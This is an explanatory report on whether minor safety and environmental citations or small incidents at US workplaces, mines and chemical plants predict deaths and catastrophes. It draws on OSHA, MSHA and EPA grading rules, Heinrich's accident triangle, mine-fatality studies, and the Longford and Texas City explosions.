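# Do minor environmental and workplace-safety violations predict serious ones?

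## How US agencies inspect sites and grade violations

US government inspectors visit factories, building sites, mines and chemical plants to check that they follow safety and environmental law. When a site has broken a specific rule, the agency can issue a formal finding, called a citation, and grade it by severity. The agencies have kept these records for decades and publish most of them. Researchers have used them to study whether sites with many minor citations later commit serious violations or have a death, an explosion, a large toxic release or a similarly serious event.

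Three federal agencies hold nearly all the evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) polices ordinary workplaces, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) polices mines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces rules on pollution and chemical accidents. They inspect at very different rates and their severity grades measure different things, which causes much of the confusion about what violations predict.

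### Who inspects what, and how often

OSHA has authority over millions of workplaces but inspects very few of them each year. It carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, calculated that federal inspectors at current staffing would need 191 years to visit every workplace once, up from 84 years in 1991, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. According to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, 21 states enforce their own standards for private employers, and these standards must be at least as effective as the federal ones.

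The workplaces OSHA inspects are not a random sample. A little under half of the 2025 inspections (13,962) were planned visits under programs for industries with known hazards. Most of the others followed a worker's complaint (6,664), a referral (6,079), or a death or catastrophe (909). Citations from inspections after a death can invalidate a study if the researcher counts them as prior violations, because they were issued after the serious event the study is trying to predict. An empty OSHA record may mean that a site has no violations or that OSHA has never inspected it.

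Mines are a much better place to study the question. Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) point out in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management* that OSHA might or might not visit a workplace, while MSHA must by law inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. States cannot take over these inspections, so one agency applies one set of rules to the whole industry. According to the National Law Review, the Labor Department's inspector general found that MSHA had left nearly 1,600 mandatory inspections unfinished from fiscal 2018 through 2021 while reporting a completion rate of almost 100 percent. That gap is small, since two visits a year to almost 13,000 mines would come to more than 100,000 inspections over four years, and practically every working mine has an inspection record.

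Most states run the main air, water and hazardous-waste programs with EPA's authorization, and state staff make most of the visits. EPA's monitoring policies set goals for them, typically a full evaluation every two years for a major source of air pollution and less often for small ones. Sites also report on themselves between visits. A plant with a permit to discharge wastewater samples its own outflow and files the results, usually for each month, and EPA's software compares each figure with the permit limit. Many water violations therefore enter the record without an inspector's involvement, and they are not citations like those OSHA and MSHA issue.

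### What the severity grades measure

OSHA grades a violation as serious when a resulting accident could well kill or seriously injure someone, and the employer knew of the condition or could have found it with reasonable diligence. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* instructs inspectors to ignore the likelihood of an accident when grading a violation. For example, an inspector who finds people working at an open edge 30 feet up considers how badly a fall could injure them. OSHA considers the likelihood of a fall only later, when it sets the penalty.

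OSHA's threshold for serious harm is also lower than the word "serious" suggests. Its list of serious injuries includes amputations, but also sprains, strains and cuts that need stitches. If a worker who tripped on a debris-covered floor would probably get only a bruise, the violation is other-than-serious. OSHA uses that grade for conditions that bear directly on safety or health but would probably not cause death or serious harm. If there is broken glass in the debris, the violation becomes serious. OSHA grades most of the violations it cites as serious, so the label does not identify a small group of dangerous employers.

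OSHA's other grades concern the employer's conduct more than the hazard:

- A willful violation is one where the employer intentionally disregarded the law or showed plain indifference to workers' safety.
- A repeat violation is one where OSHA has already cited the same employer for a substantially similar condition, normally within the past five years, and that citation has become final. The earlier citation may come from another of the company's sites, but a citation from a state agency does not count.
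- Failure to abate means that the employer never fixed a condition OSHA had cited. If the employer fixed it and it came back, OSHA treats it as a repeat.

A company that OSHA has never inspected cannot be a repeat violator, however often it breaks the rules. The repeat grade is thus partly a record of past inspections, which matters for any study that treats it as a sign of worsening behavior. (OSHA and other agencies also run programs that escalate enforcement against repeat violators.)

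OSHA can fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious or other-than-serious violation, up to $165,514 for a willful or repeat one, and up to $16,550 a day for failure to abate. Gilmore (2026) set out these maximums for OSHA's regional offices in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*. After every reduction OSHA allows, an employer may pay only $1,085 for a serious violation and nothing for an other-than-serious one. These amounts are unchanged from 2025. The law ties each year's increase to the consumer price index for the previous October, but a government shutdown left October 2025 without one, so the Labor Department announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it would make no adjustment.

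MSHA's main dividing line is the "significant and substantial" (S&S) violation, and here likelihood does count. The U.S. Department of Labor lists four elements that the agency must prove:

1. The mine violated a mandatory standard.
2. The violation contributed to a distinct safety hazard.
3. That hazard was reasonably likely to injure someone.
4. The injury was reasonably likely to be of a reasonably serious nature.

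At the second step, judges now also ask whether the hazard itself was reasonably likely to occur. The injury does not have to be grave. In a case that came before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over MSHA's citations, a judge had accepted "lacerations or eye damage" as serious enough.

A violation with a remote chance of causing death can be graded serious by OSHA but fall short of S&S at MSHA. Studies that pool the two grades, or apply a finding about one agency to the other, are comparing different judgments. Mine inspectors choose among five levels of likelihood, which the law firm Fisher Phillips lists as no likelihood, unlikely, reasonably likely, highly likely and occurred. "Occurred" calls for some caution in forecasting, because it means the accident happened before the inspector graded the violation.

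MSHA grades negligence separately, on a scale that runs up to high negligence and reckless disregard. Inspectors can assign these top two levels to a breach of any standard, so a physically trivial violation may still be graded as high negligence. The penalty formula in eCFR's *§ 100.3 Determination of penalty amount; regular assessment* gives up to 50 points for negligence and up to 88 for gravity, which combines likelihood, severity and the number of people at risk. It also adds points for the mine's size and history. It measures history in violations per inspection day instead of a raw total, a simple correction for inspection effort, meaning how often, how long and how closely inspectors look at a site. A total of 60 points or fewer brings a penalty of $168, and 140 or more brings $90,649. For "flagrant" violations, which are reckless or repeated failures to correct known dangers, MSHA's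 *Existing and Inflation-Adjusted Penalties* lists a maximum of $332,376.

MSHA graded 18 percent of the 87,372 citations and orders it issued in fiscal 2025 as significant and substantial (S&S), down from 60 percent in 1986. Mines became safer over those four decades, with the death rate per hour worked falling by about three quarters, but changes in how inspectors and courts apply the S&S test could also have moved the share. The two explanations can't be separated using the totals alone.

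EPA's grades depend mostly on the size and persistence of a breach. For water permits, a plant can receive the upper grade, significant noncompliance, for exceeding a monthly average limit by 40 percent in two months out of six (20 percent for most toxic pollutants) or by any amount in four months out of six. It can also receive that grade for filing a monitoring report more than 30 days late, so a plant that stays within its discharge limits may be graded the same as a heavy polluter. For air, high priority violations include failing to get a permit before building or altering a plant, breaching certain emission limits for seven days or more, and leaving gaps in testing or records large enough to hide whether the plant complies. The maximum penalties are $124,426 a day under the Clean Air Act and $68,445 a day under the Clean Water Act.

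None of these grades requires that anyone came to harm. A case in the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* (2015) gives an idea of how far potential harm can stretch. Workers at Waldon Health Care Center faced a small chance of catching hepatitis B, from which most people recover. The commission that reviews OSHA's citations nevertheless found serious harm likely, because a few of those who catch the virus die or never fully recover. It disregarded how slim the chance of infection was. (The case arose under the law's general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards, where the test of harm is practically the same as for a serious violation.)

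OSHA tells its inspectors that an accident does not necessarily mean the employer violated the general duty clause, and that a violation they find afterwards may be unrelated to the accident. Serious violations and serious events are therefore different outcomes, so a study showing that minor citations predict serious violations does not show that they predict deaths.

### Citations, minor injuries and near misses

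Studies of this question use three kinds of possible warning sign, and writers often quote a finding about one as though it applied to all three. A citation records what an inspector found. A minor injury is harm to a worker, such as a cut or a sprain. In this report, a near miss is a reportable accident in which nobody was hurt.

| Agency | Citations | Minor injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
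| OSHA | Public inspection database, which also covers state-run programs | Employers' injury logs, with yearly summaries that many employers must file electronically | No general duty to report them |
| MSHA | Mine Data Retrieval System | Same system, from mine operators' injury reports | Same system: gas ignitions, roof falls, floods and other listed accidents |
| EPA | Enforcement and Compliance History Online (ECHO), together with self-reported violations | Risk Management Program accident histories, if a chemical release injured someone | Same histories, if a release forced an evacuation or did significant damage but hurt nobody |

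Citation counts and injury records can both be misleading. An OSHA inspector may group several instances of a hazard under one citation, which OSHA then normally grades by the most serious instance, so the number of citations can understate the number of hazards. Employers must log any work injury that needs more than first aid, but OSHA exempts firms with ten or fewer employees and many low-hazard industries. GAO estimated that OSHA received a yearly injury summary from only 46 percent of the establishments that were required to submit one for 2018. A low injury count may mean that a site is safe or that it doesn't report its injuries. Every employer must separately report a death to OSHA within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospital stay within 24 hours.

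Near misses are the scarcest of the three. OSHA mostly learns of them during inspections, where they can show that an employer already knew about a hazard. But MSHA requires mine operators to report certain dangerous accidents even if no one is hurt. This is another reason so much of the research comes from mining.

EPA's Risk Management Program covers roughly 12,000 facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It is the main public source of data on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than everyday injuries such as falls and cuts. Each facility files a plan with a five-year accident history. The history must list any release from a covered process that killed or injured people or did significant damage on site, and any known to have caused deaths, injuries, evacuations, sheltering indoors, or property or environmental damage off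 site. A leak that workers stopped before it had any of these effects does not appear.

### Odds ratios and base rates

Most of the studies report their results as odds ratios. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 sites have many minor citations. In one year, 6 of those 1,000 sites and 18 of the other 9,000 have a fatal accident. The odds of a fatal accident are the number of sites that had one divided by the number that did not, so they are 6/994 for the heavily cited sites and 18/8,982 for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.

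The base rate is how common the event is among all sites in the period, here 24 in 10,000, or 0.24 percent. Heavy citation triples the odds of a fatal accident in this example, but 994 of the 1,000 heavily cited sites have no fatal accident that year, and 18 of the 24 accidents happen at sites with few citations. A regulator who knows the odds ratio but not the base rate can infer very little about where the next death will be.

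The invented base rate is close to a real one. MSHA's death rate for fiscal 2025 was 0.0101 per 200,000 hours worked, or about ten deaths a year per 100,000 full-time miners. At that rate, a mine with 20 full-time workers would average about one death every 500 years.

Some studies give the odds ratio per additional citation. These ratios look deceptively small because they multiply with each citation. If each citation multiplies the odds by 1.1, ten more citations multiply them by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. This assumes the tenth citation is as informative as the first, which may well be false.

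### Three readings of the record

Researchers and safety professionals disagree about what a long list of minor citations means. Some think minor violations reveal weak safety management, which sooner or later also leads to a serious violation or a death. Others think catastrophes have different causes, so a plant can keep its guardrails and paperwork in order and still have an explosion. Still others think citation counts reflect inspections as much as site conditions, because a site that gets more frequent or longer inspections, or a stricter inspector, will receive more citations even if it is no more dangerous than other sites.

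## The view that small failures reveal weak safety management

Suppose an inspector finds a conveyor belt with no guard. Someone took the guard off or never fitted it, a supervisor let the belt keep running, and nobody with control of the budget thought a new guard was worth buying. On this view, the same supervisor and budget also determine whether the plant maintains its brakes, tests the air for gas and trains new workers. The missing guard is therefore evidence about the whole plant. It can help predict a later death there even if the belt never hurts anyone, as long as both result from the same management.

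Another reason to look at small failures is that they happen often enough to compare workplaces statistically. Suppose two mines are the same size. The better one has 10 minor injuries a year and a death every 300 years. The other is so badly run that every kind of accident is three times as common, so it has 30 minor injuries a year and a death every 100 years. Counting minor injuries would distinguish the mines within a year or so, but counting deaths would not, because most managers would spend their whole career at either mine without seeing one. If one hidden quality drives both the common failures and the rare ones, the common ones are a far better measure of it. But if fatal accidents have a different cause, the worse mine's 20 extra injuries don't help predict where the next death will occur.

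### Heinrich's triangle

The view owes most to Herbert William Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929), he complained that insurers recorded which machine had injured a worker but not why the accident happened. If a worker removed the guard from a lathe against instructions and the gears injured him, the insurer recorded a lathe accident. Heinrich wanted insurers to record the cause as "disregard of instruction". He distinguished the cause from the accident, and the accident from the injury. This makes harmless accidents worth studying, since the same cause may later injure someone seriously.

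Two years later, in his book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure no one, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety professionals usually draw these figures as a triangle or pyramid. He also thought that the same methods make a factory both productive and safe. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, notes that Heinrich cited an engineering council's 1928 finding that safe factories were eleven times as likely to be productive as unsafe ones. This is close to the modern idea that the same management is responsible for everything a plant does well or badly. But Heinrich attributed 88 percent of accidents to workers' unsafe acts. People who hold the view today still use his triangle but blame management instead.

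People often quote the triangle as a ratio of small accidents to deaths, which it never was. Heinrich counted as "major" any injury that someone reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and as "minor" a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. The safety consultant Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes a safety director who thought his company had confirmed the triangle because it had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work. All 31 belong at the top. (The misreading goes both ways. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, found that Heinrich's recent critics also attribute claims to him that they do not substantiate.)

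The triangle combines two claims: that small and large accidents occur in a fixed ratio, and that they have the same causes. Wright argues that neither claim implies the other. On railways, for example, a driver who passes a red signal may kill people at a busy junction but do no harm where the track layout keeps other trains away. The mistake can have the same cause in both places, yet the ratio of harmless to fatal mistakes will be very different.

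### The fixed ratio

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his data are lost. Manuele looked for them and asked Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, but Petersen had been able to work only from the earlier editions.

The wording of the claim also changed while the numbers stayed the same. In 1931 all 330 accidents had "the same cause". The second edition replaced this with accidents of the same kind, and the third added that they involved the same person. Heinrich reported no new data to explain either change. Manuele points out that the third edition's wording has absurd implications, such as that a construction worker who steps backward into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor has ten chances in eleven of being unhurt. The fourth edition, in 1959, was the first to state that the ratio came from a study of more than 5,000 cases. If the ratio held, over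 4,500 of these were accidents that hurt nobody, yet Heinrich admitted that hardly any data on such accidents existed. Manuele doubts there was ever a database that could support the figures.

He also argues that if the ratio were fixed, halving the small accidents would halve the large ones. But US insurers' figures for 1999 and 2003 show that claims for less than $2,000 fell the most. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much, and claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much.

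This is good evidence against a fixed ratio but much weaker evidence against any link, since the expensive claims fell too. Petersen had made a similar argument from national figures covering about 40 years, in which the injury rate fell by 80 percent and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67 percent. Wright thinks these numbers look more like support for a link than a refutation, and the two declines are close. But both rates would also fall if a country's workers moved from factories into offices, whatever its safety managers did. National trends can't show whether a site with many small accidents is more dangerous than a similar site with few.

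Later researchers built their own triangles and got different ratios, several of which Wright collects. Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage for each serious injury. Skiba's German figures imply about 70,000 near accidents for each death. The ratio must vary with the type of work. Railway maintenance crews, for example, tend to have either near misses or deaths, because being hit by a train rarely causes only a minor injury.

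The fixed ratio is therefore not worth defending. The view requires only that sites with more small failures tend to have more deaths than comparable sites.

### Shared causes

Heinrich's second claim was that harmless accidents and major injuries have, on average, the same main causes. Manuele calls this a myth. In his experience, many serious injuries are one-off events in which several causes interact, and a company's earlier incident records rarely describe anything similar. He had read more than 1,700 investigation reports, but he estimated that about 80 percent of them had inadequate information on causes, so his failure to find shared causes in them is weak evidence against Heinrich's claim. He also accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a lot of energy is involved, as with powered vehicles or live electrical equipment.

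Statistics on types of accident seem to support him. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which Petersen and Nestor Roos prepared, rejected the idea that minor and serious injuries share causes because of such statistics. Handling materials accounted for 25 percent of temporary disabilities but only 6 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any temporary disabilities. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in US mines. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused the most deaths (29 percent). Handling materials caused the most lost-time injuries (34 percent) but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Roof falls made up 73 percent of near misses but only 9 percent of deaths.

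Miners mostly die in different types of accident from those that injure them. This matters a great deal to someone deciding which hazard to fix first, but less to the argument about management, because a mine that trains people badly may have both strained backs and badly driven trucks. "Handling materials" and "roof fall" are types of accident, and Heinrich complained in 1929 that insurers mistook such labels for causes.

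One of Manuele's examples fits the management argument well. A plant produces a toxic gas that nobody can see or smell. The gas alarm is old, and the system often leaks. An auditor recommends replacing it, but management refuses and cuts the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air, and eventually someone goes in and dies. Manuele uses the case to show that the worker's unsafe act was not the main cause. But the leaks, late repairs and skipped tests were all visible beforehand, and they came from the same management as the death. An inspector would still have needed to know which lapses mattered, because a simple count would have given a failing gas alarm the same weight as a blocked aisle.

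Few researchers have directly tested whether minor and serious incidents share causes. Wright coded the causes of 240 incidents at one British railway company under 21 headings. Some incidents involved deaths or injuries, some involved damage, and some were near misses. The three groups differed significantly on only three headings: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. Wright calls this "qualified support" for shared causes. I would not read it as stronger support, because a test on 240 incidents split three ways can easily miss real differences.

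Management also controls training and procedures, where the groups did differ. The incidents also came from different sources, including formal inquiries and drivers' confidential reports, which cover causes in different depth. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, later found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses in which Dutch trains passed signals at danger.

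Both railway studies compare accidents with other accidents, but the view also implies that sites with more small failures will have more deaths. Wright cites a study that found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and leaks at chemical plants, so evidence from those plants offers little support for this. The largest tests come from mines.

### Small incidents and later deaths at US mines

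In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 through 2012. They used the injuries and near misses that mine operators report to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, and did not count citations.

The analysis used each mine's incidents in one year to predict whether anyone would die there the next year. A year with several deaths counted once, so the 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch counted the same as a single death. Deaths occurred in 668 mine-years at 574 mines, about 2 percent of all the mines. Judging by how long the mines operated, roughly one mine-year in 300 had a death.

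The researchers first tested each type of incident alone. They then put all four types into one model together with the hours that employees worked, which is a measure of the mine's size. The odds ratios are per additional incident:

| Incident in the previous year | Number reported | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with hours and other incidents controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
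| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

(The paper describes these as changes in probability, but they are changes in odds. For events this rare the two are almost the same.)

Most of the association between incidents and later deaths disappears in the second column of odds ratios, largely because of mine size. In the first column, one more disabling injury goes with more than six times the odds of a death the next year, and every other type of incident predicts deaths too, as the view implies. But a mine with 500 workers will have more cuts, broken bones and deaths than a mine with five, even if the two are equally well run. In the combined model, doubling the hours worked multiplies the odds of a death by about 1.7, and ten times the hours multiplies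 them by about six.

The averages show the same thing. Mines that went on to have a death averaged 5.48 days-lost injuries the year before, compared with 0.53 at other mines, a tenfold difference. Per 200,000 hours worked, the figures were 3.62 and 1.70, a difference of only about twofold. That is still substantial, and the rate is the fairer comparison for judging management.

Moore and colleagues, writing about the same data for the mining industry, treat the two sets of odds ratios as upper and lower bounds. They reason that because hours worked also affect the number of injuries, controlling for hours may hide part of the injuries' real effect. This is possible, but the uncontrolled figures are still a poor guide to how well a mine is run. An agency that only wanted to know where deaths are likely could use them, but it could get much of the same information from hours worked.

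The two null results show that one more ordinary injury adds almost nothing to the prediction once the model includes the mine's size and its other incidents. They do not prove that ordinary injuries are uninformative. Mines with many days-lost injuries tend to have many other reportable injuries (the correlation is 0.66), so including both in a model makes it hard to separate their effects.

The remaining effect of near misses is small. Ten more near misses in a year would raise the odds of a death by about 22 percent, or from about one chance in 300 to one in 250 for a mine at the base rate. The remaining effect of a permanently disabling injury is larger, but such an injury is not a small failure.

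The results also count against any fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses predict a death as strongly as one disabling injury. They add up the 8 percent increase in odds for each near miss, but odds ratios multiply, so the number should be about 25, or about 16 with the controls in place. The order of severity doesn't fit a neat triangle either, because in the uncontrolled results, injuries with no lost working time predict deaths better than injuries with lost time.

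### Days lost to injury

Yorio and Moore found a more consistent pattern when they used the total days a mine lost to injuries in a year, including days of restricted duty. Compared with mines that lost no days, the odds of a death the next year were 2.55 times as high at mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times as high at mines that lost 17 to 100, and 17.34 times as high at mines that lost more than 100. Controlling for hours worked reduced these ratios to 0.95, 1.75 and 2.69. The first is indistinguishable from 1, which would mean no effect, but the other two are clearly above 1.

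This is the study's best evidence for a link that size alone doesn't explain. But the researchers chose the cut-offs after trying various groupings to see where the odds changed, which tends to exaggerate a result. More than 100 lost days could also come from one badly broken leg rather than many small failures.

They also tested the average number of days lost per reported incident. After controlling for hours, they found that mines averaging more than 10 days had 1.64 times the odds of a death, while mines averaging 10 or fewer did not differ significantly from mines that lost none. Severe injuries seem to account for most of the predictive value, which weakens the case for using minor injuries to predict fatal accidents.

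### Near misses before and after a death

Near misses were the only small incidents that still predicted deaths after all the controls. About three quarters of them were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. Yorio and Moore suggest that these may share their causes with fatal accidents, since many could easily have killed someone standing in the wrong place. Manuele makes a similar exception for accidents that involve a lot of energy.

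But the link may have little to do with management. Nearly half the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which are mostly open pits with no roof to fall. Even well-run underground coal mines have roof falls and explosive gas. The model controlled for hours worked but not for the mineral or for whether the mine was underground, so near misses may partly reflect how dangerous that kind of mine is. Comparing underground coal mines only with one another would be a better test of management.

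*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, covered 24,910 mines from 2006 through 2017, with 413 mine-years in which someone died. It also counted incidents rather than citations, so neither study can show that a mine with many minor violations is more likely to have a death. With hours worked held constant, each additional days-lost injury raised the odds of a death the next year by 2%, each other reportable injury by 4% and each near miss by 3%. Disabling injuries had no significant effect.

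The two studies therefore have similar results for near misses but different results for injuries. Yorio and colleagues attribute the difference to the different years and mines. The models also differ. The companion study left out the type of mine, and it tested each type of incident separately, so its estimate for days-lost injuries was not adjusted for other injuries. The disagreement over disabling injuries may be mostly noise, because the plausible ranges for the two estimates overlap widely (1.05 to 1.82 in the first study and 0.83 to 1.54 in the second). The near-miss results are not fully independent, because the studies share seven years of data and many of the same mines.

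The paper also tested the reverse, whether a death predicts later near misses and injuries. In the year after a death, mines reported 67 percent more near misses than their hours worked would predict, while none of the three types of injury rose significantly. If the mines had just become more dangerous, we would expect injuries to rise too. Yorio and colleagues think a death makes people more likely to report near misses. That fits the pattern, although mines with bad roofs could also have both more deaths and more near misses. If they are right, the number of reported near misses depends partly on how willing people are to report them, and a manager could lower it by discouraging reports without making the mine any safer.

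## The view that catastrophes have causes of their own

A manager can also actually reduce injuries without making a plant any less likely to explode. Everyday injuries mostly come from slips, falls, lifting and vehicles, and tidy floors and good gloves prevent many of them. Explosions and toxic releases come from corroded pipes, failed alarms, excessive pressure and postponed repairs, which those measures don't address.

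The standard statement of this distinction comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel. The panel contrasts personal safety, which is the prevention of everyday injuries, with process safety, which depends on how engineers design the plant, whether anyone inspects and tests the equipment, and whether the alarms work.

A firm can therefore manage personal safety well while neglecting process safety, and have excellent injury figures right up until an explosion. Some people also argue that good figures do harm, because directors who see injuries falling stop asking about process safety. Both arguments rely heavily on evidence from two disasters.

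### Longford

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, killed two workers, injured eight and cut off the state's gas supply for about two weeks. In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, the sociologist Hopkins (2003) traced the causes from the operators' mistakes up to company and government policy.

Operators were running a bypass valve by hand because an automatic valve was faulty. They ran it incorrectly, cold liquid spilled into other parts of the system, and the pumps that circulated warm oil shut down. Without the oil, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to perhaps −48°C, and its metal became brittle. When operators restarted the pumps, the warm oil cracked it. The escaping gas drifted about 170 meters to the open flame of a heater.

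The coroner's finding, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, quotes the judge who sentenced Esso for safety offenses. According to the judge, the only man there who understood the danger was a maintenance fitter who had learned about it in the Navy. He saw how cold the equipment was and left just before the explosion.

Esso measured safety by lost-time injuries, which are injuries that keep a worker off the job, and had cut them almost to zero. Hopkins argues that this focus contributed to the explosion in two ways. First, Esso gave a repair high priority if the broken equipment might make someone slip, trip or fall, but did not consider whether it might endanger the plant. The faulty valve therefore went unrepaired for two weeks. Second, staff used the incident reporting system only for events that had caused a lost-time injury or could have done so.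 A month before the explosion, the warm oil had stopped flowing and ice had formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, but nobody reported this. Hopkins thinks that a report would have led to an investigation and new training, and that trained operators would not have restarted the pumps.

The argument about reporting is the stronger of the two. Clarke's *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (2000) also describes warning incidents in June and August 1998, which Esso ignored or treated as production upsets. But Clarke says that maintenance did not contribute to the accident. The coroner's finding gives Hopkins some support on maintenance, since the valve had been malfunctioning for at least ten days and had a history of trouble going back to March. It is harder to establish that the focus on injuries delayed the repair, because Hopkins himself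 blames cost-cutting for the maintenance backlog, and cost-cutting could have delayed the repair even at a firm that never counted injuries.

Esso's reputation and audit results were also reassuring. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, notes that many in the industry had considered Esso's management system world class. Esso's parent company, Exxon, had audited it and found nothing seriously wrong. Hopkins points out that the auditors looked at the incident reporting system without noticing that nobody used it for process upsets. They also missed that Esso had never done a standard hazard study of the plant that later exploded, although it had studied the other two plants on the site.

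Longford is good evidence against using injury rates to judge process safety, but weak evidence against the view that poor management causes both small and large failures. The royal commission blamed the disaster mainly on Esso's management, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999). In Hopkins's account, Esso moved the engineers off the site, let the maintenance backlog build up and postponed the hazard study for the same reason, to save money. Someone who counted overdue repairs and missing studies instead of injuries would have had reason to worry.

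### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission the Baker panel. The panel reviewed all five of BP's US refineries. Its charter excluded the causes of the explosion, so its report is evidence about how BP managed process safety, not about what went wrong that day.

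The panel found that BP had emphasized personal safety and had greatly improved its injury rates. BP took the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it "a false sense of confidence." The panel found that BP was meanwhile failing to ensure that its refineries met its own standards on time for equipment inspections, critical alarms, emergency shutdown devices and investigations of near misses.

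There was some warning at Texas City. The refinery had two other fatal accidents in 2004, as the Chemical Safety Board pointed out when it called for the panel. BP was reassured by improving rates, but those rates described its US refineries in general, and an average can fall even when one site is doing badly.

The panel also found that people at all five refineries tolerated serious deviations from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious risks. An inspector who had known this in 2004 would have had good reason to worry about BP, but less reason to single out Texas City.

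Both inquiries followed an explosion, which limits what they can show about injury rates. Royal commissions don't investigate plants that have few injuries and no explosions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 plants have low injury rates and 3 of them explode in a decade, while 1 of the other 100 explodes. Three quarters of the explosions happen at plants with low injury rates, but those plants are a third as likely to explode as the rest. To find out whether injury rates predict explosions, researchers need to include plants that did not explode.

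### Injury rates at chemical plants

In *Linking OII and RMP data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) linked the accident histories that chemical facilities file under EPA's Risk Management Program (RMP) with the occupational illness and injury (OII) rates that the same facilities reported to OSHA for 1996–2000. One of the researchers, Isadore Rosenthal, also sat on the Baker panel. They asked whether a low injury rate indicates a low risk of a chemical accident and, separately, whether a high injury rate indicates a high risk.

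An earlier working paper by Elliott and colleagues (2007) describes how they built the sample. By December 2000, 15,219 facilities had filed accident histories with EPA. Of these, 3,201 fell within the usual scope of OSHA's injury survey, which mainly covered workplaces with at least 40 employees in certain industries. The two agencies had no common identification number, so the researchers matched names and addresses and found 922 of the 3,201 in OSHA's data. They also found 164 facilities outside the survey's usual scope, for a total of 1,086. The matched plants were slightly smaller than eligible plants without a match, but held similar amounts of hazardous chemicals and had similar accident rates.

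Of the matched plants, 95 had an accident that injured someone. Only 53 had an accident in the researchers' separate category for more serious consequences, which covered deaths, evacuations, people sheltering indoors, environmental damage, and property damage of at least $100,000.

Those 53 plants averaged 2.62 recordable injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, 24 percent below the average of 3.46 at the other plants. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.039). The two groups had almost the same rate of accidents that injured someone, at 3.36 and 3.42.

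Poultry processors have high injury rates but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have low injury rates and very large stocks. A comparison of all plants together is therefore partly a comparison of different industries, and it does not show that a plant becomes more dangerous as it prevents everyday injuries.

To correct for this, the researchers gave each plant a hazard score:

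total hazard = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ EPA's threshold quantity)

The threshold is the amount at which EPA's rules begin to apply, and EPA sets it lower for more dangerous chemicals. A plant's score rises by one point each time the amount of a chemical doubles above its threshold. A plant that holds one chemical at four times the threshold scores 2, as does a plant that holds two chemicals at twice their thresholds. The correlation between this score and the injury rate was −0.44, so plants with more dangerous stocks tended to report fewer everyday injuries.

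The researchers then estimated how the odds of an accident changed with the injury rate among plants with the same hazard score. They allowed the relationship to be curved, in case injuries mattered only above some level. The apparent advantage of a high injury rate disappeared, and they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either accidents that injured someone (p = 0.14) or accidents with more serious consequences (p = 0.091). When they looked only at food processors or only at chemical manufacturers, they again found no significant link with accidents that injured someone.

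They found no support in the data for the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of a chemical accident, and limited support for the idea that a high injury rate means a high risk. They suggested that a firm might learn to prevent only one kind of accident because fewer injuries soon reduce workers' compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion are much harder to see.

Someone who believes in shared management causes can reply that 53 plants are too few to rule out a link. If an extra 4.7 injuries per 100 workers (one standard deviation in these data) raised the odds of a serious accident by 20 percent, then by a rough calculation, a study of this size would detect the effect only about one time in four. But Yorio and Moore had more than ten times as many events and still found mostly small effects after controlling for hours worked.

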